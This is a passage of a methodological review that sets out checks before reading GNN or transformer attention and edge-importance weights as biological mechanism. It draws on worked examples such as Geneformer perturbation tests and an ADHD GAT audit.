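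A score can be weaker than a baseline and still contain something new, so Kendiukhov also tested its incremental value:

$$\Delta\mathrm{AUC} = \mathrm{AUC}(\text{gene statistics} + \text{edge score}) - \mathrm{AUC}(\text{gene statistics})$$

He fitted both models on some perturbations and tested them on others. Across 559,720 pairs of a perturbed gene and a possible target, the gene statistics together reached 0.895. Adding attention changed this by −0.0004, and adding correlation changed it by −0.002. The result was the same when he matched each gene that changed with five unchanged genes of similar expression. On the matched genes, attention alone had an AUC of 0.61 but still added nothing to the gene statistics.

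Disabling parts of the model gave a similar result. Geneformer has 324 attention heads, and disabling the 50 that best recovered TRRUST links lowered the AUC only from 0.704 to 0.701, which wasn't statistically significant. Disabling 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. The heads that look most regulatory therefore weren't especially important for this task, though all of these changes are tiny.

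To check that the test could detect a real signal, Kendiukhov simulated cells with planted regulatory links. The edge score then raised the AUC by 0.45 to 0.52, and shuffling the true targets removed the effect. This result shows that the test can detect a strong signal, but not that it can detect a weak one. The simulation made detection easier by giving all genes the same variance, which took away the strongest competing predictor.

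### Why attention can pass one test and fail the other

TRRUST records which genes a transcription factor regulates directly, whereas a perturbation experiment detects every gene that changes measurably, including those several steps downstream. Some genes are so variable or so highly expressed that almost any disturbance changes them detectably. Conversely, a direct target may not change if another regulator compensates. If attention gave that link a high weight, it would be scored as correct in the TRRUST comparison and as wrong in the perturbation test.

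A rough calculation shows how little direct regulation can matter in the second test. On average, 2.8% of the 1,999 possible targets changed, or about 56 genes per perturbation. Suppose five of these are direct targets, and an edge score ranks all five at the top but orders the other genes randomly. Its AUC is

$$\frac{5}{56}\cdot 1 + \frac{51}{56}\cdot 0.5 \approx 0.54$$

so a perfect detector of direct targets would look almost useless. Adding it to the gene statistics would raise the AUC by at most about 0.009, by moving those five genes from an average position of 0.895 to 1. Kendiukhov's dataset was large enough to detect a change of 0.005, so a perfect detector might have shown up. Attention is far from perfect at recovering direct targets, and its contribution could easily be too small to see.

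Attention may therefore be useful for choosing candidate regulatory links to test, while adding nothing to a prediction of which genes will respond. Even when it is used only to choose links, it must be compared with simple baselines. In a second cell line, RPE1, attention clearly beat correlation at predicting perturbation effects, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.66. But the gene statistics reached 0.94, and adding attention raised this by 0.0001. Attention apparently beat correlation only because it better reflected how readily each gene changes, so its higher AUC is not evidence that it captured regulation that correlation missed.

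These results are about transformers, so they don't show that edge masks in a GNN would fail in the same way, but the same test is easy to apply to GNNs. With perturbation data for genes in a protein network, a researcher can fit one model that predicts which genes respond from their expression statistics and degree, fit a second that also uses the edge-importance weights, and compare the two on perturbations that neither has seen. The first model should include degree because a hub is more likely to be connected to the perturbed gene. For a claim about direct regulation, the outcome should measure direct effects, such as expression changes soon after the perturbation combined with evidence that the transcription factor binds near the gene.

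## Checks to make before reading edges as mechanism

The checks below start with the model and its network, then move to the weights, and end with a laboratory experiment, which is the most expensive step. They are in this order because failing an early check usually makes the later ones pointless. For example, a comparison with known biology means little if the model has learned nothing from the data.

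| Step | Wrong reading it can rule out |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare the model with chance and simple baselines, without leakage | "These edges explain the disease", when the model can't recognise the disease |
| 2. Retrain on a network with shuffled names or rewired edges | "The recorded interactions matter", when any wiring would do |
| 3. Shuffle the labels and, separately, randomise the parameters | "The weights reflect what the model learned", when they come from the graph or the explainer |
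| 4. Repeat with new seeds | "These edges stand out", when another run would pick others |
| 5. Remove the edges and compare with matched random edges | "The model depends on these edges", when it reacts the same way to losing others like them |
| 6. Apply a second explainer | "The edges are important", when only one method ranks them highly |
| 7. Use independent data | "The pattern is general", when it belongs to one group of patients or one database |
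| 8. Break the interaction in living cells | "The edge causes the phenotype", when it only helps to predict it |

### Does the model predict anything?

Data leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model during its development. Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critical assessment in the age of AI*, warn that it is hard to detect and easy to cause by accident, for instance by putting similar samples in both the training and test sets or by tuning settings on the test data. In graph neural networks, the edges can also leak information. Co-expression edges calculated from all patients contain information about the test patients, and a text-mined edge may exist only because a paper already reported the disease link that the model is supposed to predict. To prevent leakage through co-expression edges, researchers need to select genes, scale the data and calculate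 the edges using only the training patients.

The baselines should include a model without a graph and one that uses only simple properties of each gene. The perturbation tests in single-cell data showed why the second is needed. If a linear model predicts as well as the GNN, the GNN may still use its edges, but its accuracy on the task is no reason to think they carry extra information.

### Does the real network matter?

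A GNN may make accurate predictions without relying much on the particular interactions in its graph. One way to check is to train the same model on a false network. Ghosh Dastidar, Fridell and colleagues did this in *Prior knowledge informs graph neural networks to improve phenotype prediction from proteomics* (2025), using blood protein data from nearly 37,000 people in the UK Biobank health study. Their graph links each protein to its functional groups in the Gene Ontology, and the main task was to predict HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. As a control, they shuffled the protein names before building the graph. The resulting false graph has the same shape but puts proteins in groups where they don't belong.

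They tested two main designs. The smaller one uses a single graph. The larger one runs two graphs side by side, one for what proteins do and one for where in the cell they are, and also passes the raw protein levels straight to the final layers. Ten training runs of each gave these results:

| Training data | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (5,858 people) | Real network better | Real network better |
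| 50% (11,715 people) | Real network better | Real network better |
| 100% | Real network better | Almost no difference |

The larger model was the most accurate overall, but with all the training data it did nearly as well on false biology as on real biology, so its accuracy can't support a mechanistic reading of its edges. Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues suggest that with enough data a large model can learn the relationships between proteins without being given them. They also found that adding more graphs built from random groups of proteins improved prediction when there was enough data. An improvement after adding a biological network could therefore come from making the model bigger, unless the control model is the same size. For some traits, including height, none of their deep models beat the linear baseline.

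In the smaller model, gradient scores ranked the group for dipeptidyl peptidase activity, which includes the established diabetes drug target DPP4, among the most important. This ranking deserves more trust than it would in the larger model, because here the real network did improve prediction. But comparing whole networks doesn't identify which edges were responsible. Calculating the same scores in the shuffled networks would help, because if a group still ranks highly after the shuffle has replaced its proteins, its rank probably comes from its size or position.

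A name shuffle gives each protein another protein's place in the network, which changes both its partners and its number of edges. Degree-preserving rewiring gives each protein new partners but keeps its number of edges. It repeatedly takes two edges, say A–B and C–D, and replaces them with A–D and C–B. Suppose the only useful information in a network is that disease proteins have more recorded edges. A model could then do better with the real network than with shuffled names, but no better than with the rewired network. A claim about particular partners therefore has to be tested against the rewired network.

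The same principle applies to explanations made of paths. Two hubs have many paths between them in almost any network, so a high path count is weak evidence on its own. *Can AI reveal the next generation of high-impact bone genomics targets?* describes a knowledge-graph search method that compares the number of paths between two nodes with the number expected from their degrees and the types of edge along the way.

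### Do the weights depend on what the model learned?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes two randomisation tests for explanations of image classifiers, and both carry over to graphs. In the label test, researchers train a second model on shuffled labels, explain both models' outputs on the same inputs and compare the rankings. On handwritten digits, integrated gradients gave explanations of the shuffled-label model that an analyst could have mistaken for real ones. In the parameter test, researchers keep the architecture and replace the trained parameters with random numbers.

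If an edge ranking stays the same when the model's parameters are randomized, training didn't produce it. If the ranking changes with random parameters but stays the same when the model is trained on shuffled labels, it may reflect something the model learned about the data, though not about the diagnosis. In the P-NET experiments described earlier, that was probably mutation frequency.

Attention weights could easily fail the parameter test. A GAT with random parameters may spread its attention fairly evenly across each gene's neighbours, which gives larger weights to edges into genes with few neighbours. A network-wide ranking will then put those edges at the top both before and after training. Comparing weights only among edges into the same gene would remove this effect.

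Passing the randomisation test doesn't prove much. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that a noisy explanation can score well because noise changes every time. A good explanation may change little when researchers randomise only the layers nearest the output, because some properties of the network's activations hardly change and the explanation keeps some of its structure.

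Noise is a particular concern with GNNExplainer because the edges it marks as important can change a lot between restarts on the same trained model. Its explanations of a trained model and a randomised one therefore need to differ clearly more than its explanations from two restarts on the trained model.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026) adapts parameter randomisation and deletion tests to graph-based weather models. It applies them to 50 randomly chosen forecast targets and, separately, to the 50 with the largest errors. The same split would make sense for patients. The tests needed adapting partly because these models connect a location's earlier weather directly to its forecast. The larger proteomics model has a similar route around its graph layers. Randomising only the graph layers in such a model may leave much of the prediction intact, which would be a reason to doubt the importance of the edges.

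### Matched removals and a second method

Edges that pass these checks should also recur across restarts and retrained models, and removing them should affect the output more than removing random edges. The random edges should match the salient ones in number and in the degrees of the genes they connect. A GCN gives larger coefficients to edges between genes with few neighbours, so an explainer that simply selected such edges could pass a test against unmatched random edges without finding anything specific to the disease.

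To draw random edges that match the salient ones by degree, a researcher can group all edges by the degrees of their two ends and replace each salient edge with a random one from the same group. If nine of 999 such sets change the output at least as much as the salient edges do, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01.

If a removal doesn't change a model's results, it is worth confirming that the removal was actually applied. When Kendiukhov disabled attention heads in Geneformer, he found that its scores changed little but its internal representations shifted, which made a failed intervention an unlikely explanation for the small change in scores.

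A second explainer is most useful if it has different weaknesses. Two methods that multiply by the input can agree just because some genes have large input values. Pairing attention with a removal test is better. Even then, the methods can legitimately disagree about interchangeable edges.

### The ADHD study as a worked audit

Nehal Ali's *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* (2026) applied many of these checks to one model. The data were gene expression measurements from the blood of 76 people, 39 with ADHD and 37 without, including 16 pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had the diagnosis. A two-layer GAT classified each person using a graph of 300 genes, with edges from co-expression and STRING.

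An earlier version of the analysis put related participants on both sides of a split, leaked information through the choice of genes, and mismatched some transcripts and genes. In that version, candidate genes from the literature on immunity and platelets formed a dense network that recurred in four or five of the five folds, and removing any of them clearly lowered the AUC. After Ali corrected these errors, only one of the genes, *RSAD2*, remained in the attention network, with a single connection that appeared in two folds. Removing it slightly raised the AUC. The corrections had only a modest effect on the model's overall performance, so the biological interpretation can change completely even when accuracy changes little.

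The corrected GAT had a mean AUC of 0.624 over 20 different ways of splitting the participants into folds, compared with 0.599 for a GCN. To test whether the GAT had found a real signal, Ali shuffled the diagnoses 150 times and retrained the model each time. Under matched conditions, the mean AUC was 0.644 with the true diagnoses and 0.613 with shuffled ones. The AUC was at least as high as the true one in 49 of the 150 shuffled runs (p = 0.327), so an AUC above 0.5 is not good evidence of a real signal here.

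The shuffled models scored well above 0.5, probably because of how the study chose when to stop training. In each fold, it kept the training epoch with the best AUC on about 15 held-out people, then reported the AUC for those same people. The best of many noisy scores tends to be above average even when there is nothing to learn. The true and shuffled models both had this advantage, so it is fair to compare them with each other but not to compare 0.624 with 0.5.

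Choosing the best epoch also weakens the comparison with simple baselines. On one split, the GAT had an AUC of 0.67 and five models without a graph had AUCs of 0.37 to 0.53. Only the GAT's score benefited from this choice, because the other models ran with fixed settings. Ali estimates that about 159 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, but that calculation also assumes that the AUC expected by chance is 0.5. If it is closer to 0.61, the effect is much smaller and the study would need far more people.

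By the order of steps above, the audit could have stopped here, but Ali also compared the attention rankings with two other measures of a gene's importance. Permutation importance is the fall in AUC when the gene's values are shuffled among the held-out people. SHAP estimates how much the gene's value changes the prediction, averaged over many combinations of the other genes. Across 475 genes, attention had a rank correlation of −0.35 with permutation importance and −0.22 with SHAP. Permutation importance and SHAP had a weak positive correlation with each other (0.27).

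Among the top 100 genes, the correlations with attention were stronger, at −0.57 for permutation importance and −0.41 for SHAP. But if "top 100" means every gene in the top 100 of at least one of the two methods, the selection itself creates a negative correlation, because a gene that ranks low on one method is included only if it ranks high on the other. Two unrelated rankings of 475 genes would then give a correlation of about −0.58. The correlations across all the genes are better evidence because they don't have this problem.

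The top 20 genes by attention included none of the top 20 by either other method. Chance alone could explain this, since two random lists of 20 from 475 genes would share fewer than one gene on average, and none about 42% of the time.

The negative correlations may have arisen because the study scored each gene by averaging attention over all its edges. This average tends to be high for genes with few neighbours, and changing such a gene may affect fewer other genes in the graph. Several high-attention genes correlated with markers of many unrelated blood cell types, so Ali suggests that attention may have followed graph connectivity or a technical factor such as total RNA yield. Comparing the attention scores with each gene's degree would test the connectivity explanation.

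The study gives good reason not to read this model's attention as biology, but it is weak evidence about attention in general. Permutation importance measures a fall in AUC, and the AUC of a model near chance has almost no room to fall. With eight patients and seven controls in a held-out fold, reversing the order of one patient-control pair changes the AUC by about 0.02, so rankings of hundreds of genes from such changes are bound to be noisy. Noise alone would push the correlations towards zero, so the negative correlations probably had a systematic cause. But the study can't show whether they would also appear in a larger dataset where the model clearly works. It also compared genes rather than edges, and averaged the attention weights instead of following them to the output as GATT does.

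In the audit, Ali used the 150 models with shuffled diagnoses only to obtain AUCs. Examining their attention rankings as well would have taken little extra work and shown whether the real diagnoses affected which genes received attention.

### Independent data

Repeating the analysis in new patients tests whether the prediction and its explanation hold outside the original group, while a new kind of measurement can test the edge itself. Ali found no suitable public dataset of whole-blood samples for repeating the ADHD analysis. In standard tests on the existing data, including comparisons within the twin pairs, no gene's expression differed reliably with the diagnosis.

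A reference database is independent only if its contents were not used to build the graph or the labels. Allemailem and colleagues recommend checking for this overlap before counting agreement with the database as support. Even databases with no records in common can share a bias towards the same genes. Schwartz and colleagues describe an analysis of nearly 600,000 publications in which a handful of human proteins had thousands of papers each and hundreds had none.

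Results can also change between experiments, so a study that uses only one dataset may reach a conclusion that another dataset would contradict. When experiments reduced gene activity, attention matched simple correlation in one cell line and beat it in another, as described earlier. When experiments increased gene activity in K562 cells instead, Kendiukhov found attention did worse than correlation, with an AUC of 0.55 against 0.65.

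Laboratory perturbation data are among the most useful references because they record what happened after someone changed the cell. *Chromatin interaction–aware gene regulatory modeling with graph attention networks* used them to test GraphReg, a model that predicts gene activity from DNA regions and the contacts between them. The test compared the model's feature attributions with experiments that used CRISPR to silence candidate enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that raise a gene's activity. The attributions identified functional enhancers more accurately than a convolutional network or a formula based on each region's activity and its contact with the gene. They score DNA regions rather than edges in the graph, but each score for a given gene implies a link between a region and that gene, which the CRISPR data test.

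### Breaking one interaction

Knocking out a gene removes all of its protein's interactions at once. If a protein has 50 partners and its loss worsens a disease, the experiment implicates the protein but doesn't show which interaction was responsible. To test the edge between proteins A and T, an experiment has to leave both proteins in the cell and disrupt only the contact between them.

To test an edge between proteins A and T, a researcher might mutate A's binding surface to break their contact without disrupting A's other functions. The researcher would need to confirm that A no longer binds T, that the cell still makes normal amounts of A, and that A still binds its other partners. If the phenotype changes, the next step is a matching mutation in T that restores the contact. If that also restores the original phenotype, side effects of the first mutation become an unlikely explanation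 for the change.

Disease mutations sometimes break interactions naturally, but they rarely break only one. *Graph and Hypergraph Theories Applied to Dynamic Protein–Protein Interaction Network Analysis* notes that mutations in the cancer gene *TP53* can disrupt its protein's interactions with PTEN and MDM2 and help create new ones. A patient with such a mutation has several altered edges, and the effect of any one is hard to separate from the rest.

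Regulatory edges are often easier to isolate, because the regulator binds a specific stretch of DNA or RNA. *RGS10 deficiency facilitates distant metastasis by inducing epithelial–mesenchymal transition in breast cancer* reports a common test of such an edge. The researchers attached part of the *RGS10* RNA to a gene for a light-producing enzyme, in one version with the predicted microRNA binding site intact and in another with it mutated. They then added the microRNA and measured the light. If the light dims only when the site is intact, the microRNA acts through that site.

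Another approach separates direct regulation from effects that pass through other genes. *Conservation and divergence of regulatory architecture in nitrate-responsive plant gene circuits* describes experiments that used a drug to activate transcription factors introduced into plant cells. The cells also received cycloheximide, which blocks the production of new proteins, so a target that still responded did not need the cell to make an intermediate regulator first. The experiments confirmed a chain in which ARF18 represses *ANAC032*, ANAC032 represses *NLP7*, and NLP7 activates *NIR1*.

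Both assays can show that a regulatory link exists. Connecting the link to a disease would take a further experiment, such as editing the binding site in the genome and measuring the phenotype. If breaking one interaction changes nothing, the cell may have another route with the same effect, and the researcher would have to block both routes together to test this. Two edges that are interchangeable in the model are reasonable candidates for this test, but they may not be interchangeable in the cell.

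### Has anyone tested a selected edge?

No published study appears to have selected an edge from a GNN explanation, broken that interaction in the laboratory and reported the result. The nearest case is retrospective. In *Predicting gene expression state and prioritizing putative enhancers using 5hmC signal*, Gonzalez-Avalos, Onodera and colleagues (2024) trained a GNN to use 5hmC, a chemical mark on DNA that is common at active genes, to predict whether a gene has high or low expression. They divided the mouse genome into windows of 10,000 DNA letters (10 kb) and connected each window to the ten it touches most strongly in the folded chromosome.

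The model passed a version of the network check, since its performance fell in all six cell types when the researchers replaced these contacts with the ten nearest windows along the DNA. The researchers then used GNNExplainer to rank the contacts of *Aicda*, a gene that B cells need to switch between types of antibody. The top ten included the windows containing two enhancers, TetE1 and TetE2, which the same group had already validated experimentally. For *Il4*, an immune gene in a type of T cell, four of the top ten contained known regulatory regions.

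These correct answers may have been easy to get. The *Aicda* enhancers lie only about 10 and 26 kb from the start of the gene, and nearby stretches of DNA usually touch each other often, so both were probably among *Aicda*'s ten or so neighbours in the graph. If GNNExplainer ranked only those neighbours, its top ten would almost certainly have included both enhancers. The right comparison would be a list of the ten strongest contacts, made without any model.

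The explanation also highlighted two new regions, about 160 and 260 kb from *Aicda*, in activated B cells but not in resting ones. Like the known enhancers, both gained 5hmC after activation. Gonzalez-Avalos and colleagues did not test these regions but called for experiments, possibly with the known enhancers disrupted at the same time. Such experiments would be a much harder test of the explanation, because nobody yet knows whether these regions regulate *Aicda*.

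Laboratories have tested GNN outputs other than edge explanations. *Deep Learning-Enabled Multi-Omics Integration* reports that *Synthetic lethal connectivity and graph transformer improve synthetic lethality prediction* (Fan, Gökbağ and colleagues, 2024) included a model-guided CRISPR experiment. It disabled genes in pairs to find synthetic lethal pairs, in which losing both genes kills the cell but losing either one doesn't. Disabling both genes is the right test for such an edge, since the edge is defined by the effect of losing both. But the experiment tested edges that the model predicted, not edges that explained a prediction.

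*Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* describes a success that started from explanations. Wong and colleagues extracted the chemical substructures behind a GNN's predictions of antibiotic activity, which led them to a new structural class that worked against resistant bacteria in infected mice. The result shows that explanations can guide a search for drugs. But the nodes in those graphs are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds, so it doesn't test whether a salient edge in a protein or gene network reflects a real mechanism.

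Studies of signalling networks have mostly stopped before laboratory testing. For example, *Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology* adapts GNNExplainer to find the edges behind a predicted drug response, but presents the subgraphs as testable hypotheses and leaves the laboratory work to later studies.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

A paper's claims can be stronger than its checks support. Sun and colleagues conclude that they "demonstrate" that certain chromosome contacts can serve as structural determinants of DNA breaks, but their evidence is a predictive model, GNNExplainer's rankings and the overlap of those contacts with known genome features. That evidence can support a weaker claim they make elsewhere in the paper, that 1,242 chromosome loops are candidates for experiments.

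*Graph-based representations in modern protein science* explains that researchers may choose a GNN's edges because they help the model learn, for example by joining each amino acid to its nearest neighbours in space. Such an edge needn't represent a biological function, however much the model uses it. *From descriptive to generative* similarly treats attention between two cells in tissue data as computational evidence, not a measurement of communication between them.

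Allemailem and colleagues propose a six-item reporting standard that covers the choice of method, faithfulness, stability, external evidence, bias and the next study to run. They haven't tested the standard empirically, and they say that an explanation that satisfies all six items is still a computational hypothesis, though a well-audited one.

Some of the claims below can also be true when others are false. A model that predicts no better than chance still uses some of its edges, so a claim about which edges it uses can be true even if its predictions are inaccurate. An interaction can cause a disease even if no model used it. Each claim about the biology therefore needs its own evidence.

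| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "The model used this edge for this prediction" | The weight depends on the trained parameters and recurs across restarts. Removing the edge, alone or with its substitutes, changes the output more than removing matched random edges. Any disagreement with a second explainer has a known cause. |
| "Models trained on these data tend to use this edge" | The same results in several retrained models, and a clear difference from models trained on shuffled labels. |
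| "This interaction helps to predict the phenotype" | All of the above in a model that beats chance and simple baselines without leakage. The real network beats a rewired one, losing the edge and its substitutes lowers accuracy even after retraining, and the result holds in independent patients. |
| "This interaction occurs in the relevant cells" | An assay of binding or direct regulation in those cells. |
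| "This gene affects the phenotype" | A change in the phenotype after someone disables or silences the gene. |
| "This interaction causes the phenotype" | A change in the phenotype after someone breaks the interaction but leaves both partners and their other interactions intact, ideally with a reversal when the interaction returns. |
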